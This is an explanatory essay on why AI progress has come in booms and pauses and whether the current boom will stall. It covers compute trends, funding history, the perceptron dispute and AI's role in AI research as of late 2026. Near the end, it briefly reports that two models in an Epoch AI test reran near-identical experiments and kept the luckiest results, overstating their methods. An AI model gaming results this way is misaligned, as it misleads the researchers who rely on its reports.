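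But extra compute alone doesn't produce progress. Millidge points out that anyone can test a slightly bigger model, so researchers would have discovered the benefits of scale much earlier if size had been enough. A large training run also needs suitable data, a design that stays stable as it grows, a good rule for adjusting the parameters, and software that can keep many chips working together. If any of these fails, the extra compute is largely wasted.

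Progress might have continued without large machines, even though recent ideas worked best on them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed such ideas because they expected to have more compute every year. If their compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that made better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The 155-fold estimate would then be too low, because it assumes that researchers with limited compute would have had the same ideas.

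## Why would steadily improving computers produce sudden booms?

For most of the twentieth century, the computing power a dollar could buy grew about a thousandfold every twenty years, during both AI booms and AI winters. If AI's abilities had followed this growth, they would have improved steadily, without booms. Either something turned the gradual improvement in computers into sudden progress in AI, or the booms had another cause.

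### Thresholds

A program can improve for years without anyone outside the laboratory noticing, because it isn't yet good enough to use. IBM's 1984 speech recogniser took about 7,000 times as long to transcribe a sentence as a person took to say it. By the late 1990s, a home computer could roughly keep up with a speaker. At a steady rate of improvement, speed would have doubled about every 14 months. Halfway through that period, the program would have been 85 times faster than in 1984, but nobody would have bought it because it would still have needed seven minutes to transcribe a five-second sentence. The last few doublings were no larger than the earlier ones, but they made the program fast enough to sell.

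A method may also go unnoticed because a rival is still ahead. Suppose hand-designed programs mislabel 26% of a set of photographs and improve by half a percentage point a year, while neural networks mislabel 50% at first but improve by four points a year as computers get cheaper.

| Year | Hand-designed programs | Neural networks | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 50% | 26% |
| 3 | 24.5% | 38% | 24.5% |
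| 6 | 23% | 26% | 23% |
| 9 | 21.5% | 14% | 14% |

The best result rises three points in six years and then nine points in three. This looks like a pause followed by a boom, even though each method improves at a constant rate throughout. The best ImageNet contest results followed a similar pattern, changing little between 2010 and 2011 and then jumping with AlexNet in 2012. But nobody had entered a network like AlexNet before, so we can't tell from the contest results whether such networks had been catching up gradually.

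Thresholds explain why a single application seems to arrive suddenly. They explain a boom across the whole field less well, because different tasks have different thresholds. Neural networks were reading cheques by the mid-1990s, recognised traffic signs better than people in 2011 and won a contest for classifying everyday photographs in 2012. Many small steps at different dates would add up to nearly steady progress, unless something else made many applications advance together.

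### Joint requirements

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* names computing, data and algorithms as the three fundamental factors in machine learning. If a task can't do without any of them, the scarcest one sets the limit. Suppose we measure each as a share of what the task needs:

result = the smallest of (computing, data, method)

If a laboratory has a good enough method and four times the computing power it needs, but only 1% of the data it needs, it gets 1% of the way to its goal, and doubling its computing power doesn't help. If somebody then releases a large enough dataset, the laboratory can suddenly use computing power that had been building up for years.

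Datasets don't grow as steadily as computer chips improve. In image recognition, the methods and graphics chips came first, and then the data arrived all at once with ImageNet, which had about 1,500 times as many pictures as Caltech 101. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that backpropagation also depended on both computing power and training data.

A weakness of this explanation is that it is easy to name a missing ingredient after any delay. But it does predict that adding the scarce ingredient should bring quick progress, while adding more of another should not. ImageNet fits this reasonably well, because its pictures alone brought little progress until AlexNet combined them with a large network and GPUs.

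### Investment that follows a demonstration

People spend more on a method after it produces a convincing result. The larger budget pays for bigger computers, which produce better results, and those results attract more money. Spending can therefore rise much faster than the price of computing falls.

Training compute shows this clearly. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, it doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010, in line with the improvement in chips, and about every six months afterwards. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026, gives recent rates for the largest language models and for the chips they run on. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the rates compare like this:

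| What grew | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 1952–2010 | About 20 months | 17 years |
| Training compute, 2010–2022 | About 6 months | 5 years |
| Training compute of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 4.3 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | About 20 months | 17 years |

Computing per dollar now grows about as fast as training compute did before 2010 (compare the first and last rows), so faster improvement in chips can't explain why training compute now grows so much faster. Most of the difference comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Multiplying these gives 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold growth it measures in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of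 the total. The estimates cover slightly different years, so the close match is partly luck, but Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. Some of that money pays for longer training runs rather than more chips, and longer runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, more than any other model Epoch AI knows of. That is about a billion times as much as AlexNet took less than thirteen years earlier. At the pre-2010 rate, training compute would have grown only about 200-fold in that time.

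The timing also suggests that spending responded to results. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* found that training compute began growing faster around 2010 but did not jump, which looks more like growing budgets than the sudden arrival of a much better machine. In late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, a group of systems appeared that needed 10 to 100 times as much training compute as others of the time, all of them from large corporations.

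The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 seems to have brought in many more buyers of AI chips without making the largest training runs grow any faster. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since. But the largest training runs had already been growing fivefold a year since 2020. Nvidia's H100 chip also became widely available at about the time of ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT may not explain all of the surge in sales.

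The early growth rates are less certain than the table suggests. The pre-2010 figure is based on only 19 systems, and its plausible range is 17 to 29 months. Estimates for individual systems can also change a lot. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Epoch AI's later figures put that ratio at nearly 500. Even so, errors like these are too small to explain the gap between 20 months and six, and moving the start of the fast period from 2010 to 2012 barely changes the result.

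### The case that promises drive the cycle

A rival explanation is that booms begin with people's expectations, rather than with a technical demonstration that attracts investment. *AI in the hype cycle* (2019), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, attributes many of AI's ups and downs to exaggerated expectations that ended in disappointment. On this view, funding rises when researchers make exciting promises and falls when the promises fail, regardless of what is happening to computers.

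Sociologists have studied this in other fields. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises give new technologies their momentum, especially when a technology still needs investment but has not yet shown its practical value. Researchers at that stage have nothing to sell, so they can offer funders only a promise. An article from 4S, a society for the social study of science, adds that shared excitement attracts new participants as well as money, and pressures everyone to respond quickly.

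AI's founders made grand promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation within "much less than 25 years". When the mathematician Richard Bellman complained that such statements by Simon and Allen Newell were "not scientific writing", they replied that responsible scientists had a duty to warn society of what was coming. An essay in Technology's Stories describes such promises as a successful way to win over the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA.

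Losing one sponsor could do great damage to AI research. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) cites a report estimating that ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. Haigh, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, gives three reasons for this dependence: a few well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, they needed large, expensive computers, and for decades they produced little that anyone could sell. The field therefore depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close.

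### How the perceptron lost its backers

The dispute over Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron is the best test of this explanation, because Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved. It began with publicity in July 1958, when the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded Rosenblatt, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. The New York Times reported that the navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The demonstration was a simulation that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and it was correct in 97 of 100 trials. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding at ONR, told Olazaran that a government agency needed publicity to keep its public support, so the sponsor had as much reason to make promises as the researcher did.

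Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, thought the approach was a dead end. He and Seymour Papert began the work that became *Perceptrons* around 1963. Both later said competition for funding was part of their motive. Neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", Minsky recalled, and he and Papert wanted to show what such machines could not do.

The three main American neural network projects were already in trouble by about 1965, before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book often blamed for killing the field. None of them could train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Widrow moved on to antennas that learned to filter out interference, where the training rule from his neural networks worked well. At about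 the same time, Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network and started building a robot that used symbolic AI.

Rosenblatt continued, but with little money. ONR's grants were typically $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never won support on that scale. Yovits doubted that more money would have helped, saying, "I'm not quite sure what would have been done with it."

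Olazaran doesn't think technical failure settled the dispute. Minsky and Papert had proved their results for single-layer networks, but they offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending the networks to several layers would be sterile. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored. Yet most of the field took the book as a verdict on neural networks of every kind. Olazaran thinks this happened because symbolic AI had ARPA's money and the best access to digital computers, and because two of the three groups that might have answered the book had already left the subject. In a later article, he argues that this verdict became the official history because symbolic AI was already established as the legitimate approach.

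Olazaran is right that the proofs did not justify so broad a conclusion. But he also argues that one side's technical superiority results from winning a dispute and so can't explain why it won. That goes too far here, because Widrow and Rosen had every reason to make their own machines succeed and gave up because they couldn't train them. Olazaran interviewed them in 1989, after backpropagation had made it obvious that a training method had been missing, so hindsight may have sharpened their memories. However, J. K. Hawkins had described the same gap in a 1961 review of the field, and so had Nils Nilsson, a member of Rosen's group, in 1965.

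The dispute probably delayed the solution. Amari and Linnainmaa published ways to train several layers in 1967 and 1970, but by then few American researchers were looking for one, and backpropagation caught on only in 1986. The dispute probably delayed the deep learning boom much less, because researchers with backpropagation in 1970 would still have lacked millions of digital photographs and cheap parallel chips.

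### Did results or money move first?

If promises and fashion alone drive the cycle, funding should sometimes collapse while results are still good. If technical limits drive it, results should stall before funding falls.

| Loss of funding | What came before it |
|---|---|
| Perceptrons, about 1965 | Failed attempts to train more than one layer |
| American machine translation, 1966 | About a decade of research that had produced poor translations |
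| British AI, after 1973 | Widespread disappointment, and a funding council that already had doubts |
| ARPA's freer grants, 1973 | Concern in Congress about military influence on universities |
| DARPA's self-driving vehicle, 1987 | Four disappointing years, and federal budget cuts |

In four of the five cases, disappointing results came first, although politics or budgets also played a part in some. The exception is the 1973 restriction on ARPA, which grew out of the Vietnam War and applied to every field the agency funded. An earlier law, the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget, required military research to show a direct military use, and a colleague of Rosenblatt's blamed it for the loss of his last large grants. Growth in American science funding as a whole had also slowed from about 1965, so some of AI's funding problems in these years had little to do with AI.

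The table can't completely separate the two explanations, because people judge results against what they were promised. In 1958, a perceptron that told left from right would have seemed a respectable result for a learning machine if nobody had promised consciousness. With more modest promises, the same rate of progress might have kept its funding.

Machine translation comes closest to being a boom that new money started without a technical advance. About a decade of government funding followed the IBM and Georgetown demonstration of 1954, but the research produced no system that ALPAC considered useful. Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing programme also spent heavily on future technology, but they began after expert systems had started to pay off at the Digital Equipment Corporation, so they enlarged an existing boom.

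Neural networks in the late 1980s are a more revealing case, because researchers had both a sound method and money. Backpropagation became popular in 1986, and about 1,500 people attended a neural network conference in San Diego the following year. Olazaran cites a count in which the research community grew from 200 to 1,200 people between 1986 and 1988, although the 60% annual growth rate given with it would have taken nearly four years to produce that increase. DARPA began a study of neural networks in October 1987, and the official who sponsored it called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". A proposal followed for a $390 million programme over eight years, but DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months. Japan, West Germany and the European Community also funded neural networks, and by the end of 1990 about 300 companies were selling products based on them.

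By the mid-1990s neural networks were out of favour again. The money had paid for useful research, and LeCun's cheque reader was a success, but harder tasks still needed far more data and cheaper computing. This is good evidence that progress required methods, data and computing together, since neither a working method nor enthusiastic sponsors could make up for the lack of data and affordable computing. The timing also counts against the idea that all of AI went in and out of fashion together, because DARPA began funding neural networks more generously just as it was cutting back on its older AI projects and investors were abandoning expert systems.

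None of these cases shows money alone producing a lasting improvement in what AI could do, though funding often increased the number of people, companies and conferences in the field. The cases are few, and histories probably leave out programmes that spent heavily and achieved nothing.

### Where the two explanations meet

The price of computing helps explain why promises mattered so much. Researchers who needed a very expensive computer had to offer a sponsor something that justified the cost, while mathematicians, who needed little equipment, could promise less. As computers became cheaper, more people could work on AI without a large sponsor, which is partly why the field could spread to many universities in the 1970s even as ARPA became stricter.

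Overly high expectations can also end a boom while the technology is still improving. Suppose that a program's usefulness grows by 10% a year and investors, impressed by an early success, expect 30%. After five years the program is 61% more useful, but investors expected 271%. They may conclude that the technology has failed and stop funding it. This would produce an AI winter without a pause in technical progress, much like the years after 1987, when speech recognition kept improving.

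Marvin Denicoff, who also worked at ONR, believed that a new research programme makes 80 to 90% of its progress within a few years, and that funders then move their money to the next exciting field. He called this a theory and had no figures to support it. If he was right, investors who extrapolate from early progress will often be disappointed. This mistake is more likely just after a new method overtakes the old ones, because progress looks fastest then.

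Other technologies have also had booms and crashes. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) gives the example of American railways, whose owners borrowed heavily to build more lines than the country yet needed. When investors stopped buying their bonds, many companies went bankrupt and the financial panic of 1873 followed. The internet companies of the late 1990s had a similar crash. Railways and the internet still worked, and eventually did much of what people had expected of them, so a collapse in investment is weak evidence that a technology has reached its limits.

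Early AI researchers depended on sponsors partly because they had almost nothing to sell. AI companies now have revenue, and Epoch AI reports that rapid growth in both revenue and outside funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing faster than computing has grown worldwide. But at the end of 2025, customers were not yet paying for most of the boom. EconoFact described income from AI software as still quite limited then, while the makers of advanced chips were earning enormous profits from companies that expected the income to come later.

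## Does the record predict another pause?

By the conventional dates, two AI booms have ended, and a winter followed each of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for guessing from a handful of cases, shows how little this tells us. If something has happened s times out of n, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The estimate depends on a dispute among historians over whether the first winter happened. If both booms were followed by winters, the formula gives a 3/4 chance that the next one will be too. If Haigh is right that the first winter never happened, the chance falls to 1/2, the same as the formula gives with no cases at all.

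There is even less evidence about pauses in ability. The evidence for one in the 1970s is too weak to count, and programs kept improving after 1987. That leaves one usable case, in which no pause occurred, so the formula gives a 1/3 chance of a pause. The formula also treats every boom as a repeat of the same experiment, though the startups that sold expert systems had little in common with Google or Nvidia. None of these figures shows when the present boom might end.

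Investment booms provide a larger sample. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) draws on Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies, about 200 of which had a boom that required building a lot of physical equipment. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. The AI boom resembles the booms that ended in a bust in two ways: investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction.

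After a bust, a technology may keep spreading or may stall for decades. Gildea's examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Bicycles kept getting cheaper and more common after the crash, while American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about thirty years.

### The comparison with expert systems

Senator compares the present boom with the one in expert systems, which collapsed when customers found them brittle and expensive to maintain. Research interest has grown even faster this time. At the AAAI conference, the number of papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in their titles rose from two in 2023 to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. In 1982, nine titles contained the word "expert", though the conference was much smaller then.

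Business use shows a similar gap between enthusiasm and results. By 2024 companies were investing more than $252 billion a year in AI, and 78% of organisations used it for at least one function. But Senator also cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. AI customers in the 1980s had the same trouble turning a promising tool into something their business could use.

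The AI hardware business is much stronger now than it was when Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mostly to research laboratories. Today's AI chips come from some of the richest corporations in the world and work alongside other computing equipment. Language models also avoid the main cause of expert systems' failure, the need to interview a specialist for every rule, because they learn from existing text.

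Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, people notice that their inflated expectations have failed, and funding dries up. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. Senator thinks realism is by far the most likely outcome and hopes for it.

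Senator deliberately leaves aside how far language models can go in this comparison. It is therefore a forecast about investors and research fashions, and it could be right even if the models keep improving steadily. Senator finished it in 2025, before most of the results that now count against a pause.

### Will neural networks run out of steam?

In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) compares neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, with steam power. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712. More than fifty years later, a new design made them efficient enough to drive factories, and later improvements made them usable on rivers, railways and oceans. Steam turbines, which date from 1884, still generate much of our electricity. But from about 1900, steam was no longer the best choice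 for new uses such as cars and aircraft.

Brooks concludes that today's learning methods may also stop solving new problems, and that nobody knows when. He adds that their successors will take decades to develop, so researchers should be working on them now. In an earlier essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) says a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. A "gold rush" often follows, with a major improvement about every six months.

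The history of steam power supports part of this argument. Steam stayed important for new inventions for almost two centuries, and improvements gave it new uses several times, so a long run of success doesn't mean the end is near. Engines also kept improving as steam declined, because petrol and electric cars had appeared at the same time as steam cars, and petrol engines took over. Progress would have paused only if steam had failed before a replacement was ready.

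Brooks's timescales suggest that a successor to today's methods might already be under development, since a method that takes over in 2035 should already exist in some laboratory. Neural networks were unfashionable for decades, and few people in 1995 would have expected them to become the dominant method.

### Money, electricity and memory chips

Training compute can't keep growing at its present rate for much longer, even if the methods keep working. Epoch AI estimates that it grows about fivefold a year, mostly because developers spend 3.5 times as much each year. MIT FutureTech estimates that training a frontier model today costs $105 million. If spending keeps growing at the same rate, a training run would cost $1 trillion in a little over seven years. MIT FutureTech calculates that spending on training would exceed world economic output by 2040.

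Electricity sets a limit too. MIT FutureTech assumes that an H100 chip works at 40% of its top speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (990 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

A developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish the run in three months. At 700 watts each, they draw about 22 megawatts, not counting cooling. Fivefold growth each year for five years would multiply this by 3,125, to about 70 gigawatts, roughly twice Britain's average electricity use. If chips did 1.4 times as much work per watt each year as the year before, the run would still need about 13 gigawatts.

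Memory chips may be the nearest limit. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements already take about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in December 2026. Until manufacturers build more factories, AI's supply could at most roughly double, which would leave no memory for phone and computer makers.

Reaching these limits would slow progress but not necessarily stop it. If better methods and data halve the compute needed for a given result each year, which is near the middle of the historical estimates, fivefold annual growth in compute has about the same effect as tenfold growth with fixed methods. If spending stopped growing, better chips would still provide about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year. Combined with better methods and data, that would have the same effect as threefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, progress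 would continue at almost half its present speed.

That may be too optimistic, because many recent ideas worked best on ever larger machines. In the worst case, with no help from new methods, progress would fall to about a sixth of its present speed, which would feel like a pause to anyone used to the past few years.

### The plateau reports of 2024 and 2025

People have already announced the end of rapid progress at least twice in this boom. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that gains had levelled off from scaling up pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

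Two months before those reports, OpenAI had released an early version of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answered. In one common form of this training, the model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, and the computer weights each attempt by

score − average score of the group

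If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong ones slightly less likely. Over many problems, the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as checking its work or trying a second approach.

If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 57% for a model that solves the problem one time in ten, but about 1 in 125,000 for a model that solves it one time in a million. The method therefore depended on pre-trained models that could already succeed occasionally, and training those had taken enormous amounts of computing.

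The gains were large. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its main chat model of 2024, solved 12% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard American high school mathematics contest, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem.

Talk of a plateau returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it less impressive than expected. Senator cites the release as one reason for growing doubt that larger models alone would lead to artificial general intelligence. But METR, a research group that tests AI systems, still found improvement. It estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier.

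### What models can do in late 2026

Progress since then has been rapid. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on a broad index of AI ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The model Google had released about seven months earlier, its previous one above the cheaper Flash class, scored 30.

AI agents can also do much longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's agents could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

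AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for generations. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

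### Did reasoning models end a pause?

The dates fit the rule badly. Under the rule, a new method restarts progress after it stops, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model before the plateau reports appeared. Those reports were about pre-training. The best results kept rising because a second method, the one used in reasoning models, had begun to contribute, much as neural networks overtook hand-designed vision programs that were barely improving.

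Whether AI progress seems to have paused depends a lot on which systems people watch. Someone who judged AI only by ordinary chat models might have seen a pause in late 2024, just as someone who watched expert systems and ignored speech recognition would have seen one in the 1990s.

A defender of the rule could plausibly reply that reasoning methods prevented a pause. This fits the narrower version of the rule, in which individual methods stall and new ones take over. But the reply is hard to check, because developers rarely publish how a model performs before its reinforcement learning. It also turns the rule into a claim about pauses that never happened, which no historical record could refute.

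### Paying customers

The present boom has commercial revenue, which earlier ones largely lacked. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They note that past busts followed construction that outpaced demand from paying customers, which hasn't happened with AI so far.

The margin depends on continued growth. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in total. The 143% figure may overstate the industry's strength, because AI developers are among the biggest buyers of computing and part of what they pay comes from investors rather than from their own customers. If investors cut their funding, some of this revenue would disappear.

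Revenue therefore makes a sudden AI winter less likely than it was in 1987, but one could still happen. Revenue does even less to prevent a pause in technical progress, since a company can sell a useful product for years without improving it.

### AI's share of AI research

If AI systems can do AI research, they might find the next method before progress with the current ones stalls. No earlier boom had this possibility, so the record offers little evidence about it. Measurements from autumn 2026 show large gains on parts of the research, but there is much less agreement about the overall gain.

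Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, that OpenAI's agents do the equivalent of three days' work for every day its human researchers work. This figure doesn't measure the value of that work. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such figures because research has many other bottlenecks. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

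In November OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

Speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole by less. Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, and AI agents make the other half ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, so research speeds up about 1.8-fold. Even infinitely fast agents could only double its speed, unless they also reduced the number or size of experiments needed.

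The strongest evidence of faster overall progress comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The plausible range was 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

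The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders can't check it.

Google's evidence is mixed on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).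 The term usually suggests AI that makes each generation of AI arrive faster, but the article uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. AI could help in these ways without much changing the overall pace of progress.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI can invent a new method, the ability that would matter most for ending a pause. Two models had 3,000 GPU-hours each to find a training technique as good as one that people had recently published in a paper neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for its slower training, and seemed to have copied earlier ideas. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and used the luckiest results, which made their methods look better than they were.

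This was one task with one human paper for comparison, and Owen and Bye expect the results to improve quickly. For now, AI seems much better at speeding up work on known methods than at discovering replacements for them. It may therefore delay a pause by getting more out of current methods, but there is little evidence yet that it could end one by itself.

### MIT FutureTech's three futures

MIT FutureTech describes three possible futures that differ mainly in how much more computing it would take to reach transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to cause dramatic and lasting economic growth.

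| How far away is transformative AI? | What happens to spending? | What happens to progress? |
|---|---|---|
| A few more tenfold increases in computing | Investors pay for a final push without needing quick returns | Transformative AI arrives within a few years |
| Further than investors can pay for in advance | It slows to match revenue but still grows quickly | It continues faster than improvements in chips alone would allow |
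| Many tenfold increases away, and larger models bring in too little extra money | It slows sharply | It waits for decades of gradual improvement in chips |

Only the third future resembles a pause, and even there chips would keep improving.

The evidence so far fits the first two futures better, because revenue is growing and larger budgets still bring better models. But the futures differ in what happens when spending reaches its limits. It hasn't reached them yet, so a good year in 2026 is weak evidence of which future is right. MIT FutureTech expects the next few years to show which is right.

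In all three futures, progress depends mainly on computing power. This probably makes the third too pessimistic, since better data and training methods could still reduce the computing power needed for a given result.

### How to tell a pause from a slowdown in spending

Falling share prices, cancelled data centres and layoffs would show that investors had changed their minds, but not whether AI had stopped improving. Cheaper AI services would be weak evidence that it was still improving, because better chips lower prices even when the models stay the same. Comparing old and new models directly would be more useful.

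| Comparison | If only spending has slowed | If ability has paused |
|---|---|---|
| New and old models trained with equal compute | The new models are better | They score about the same |
| Larger and smaller training runs that use current methods | The larger runs still give better models | The extra size brings little or nothing |
| The longest tasks that the best agents can finish | They keep getting longer, perhaps more slowly | They stay about the same length |

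To recognize another pause, researchers would need hard tests, because a model that already answers 98% of the questions has almost no room to raise its score. They would also need to measure several kinds of ability, because one method can fail while another succeeds, as happened in late 2024.

Unreleased models make the comparison harder. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate apart from one sudden jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the company's internal models are included. A company that withheld its best models for safety or commercial reasons could therefore appear to have stopped improving while its research was speeding up.
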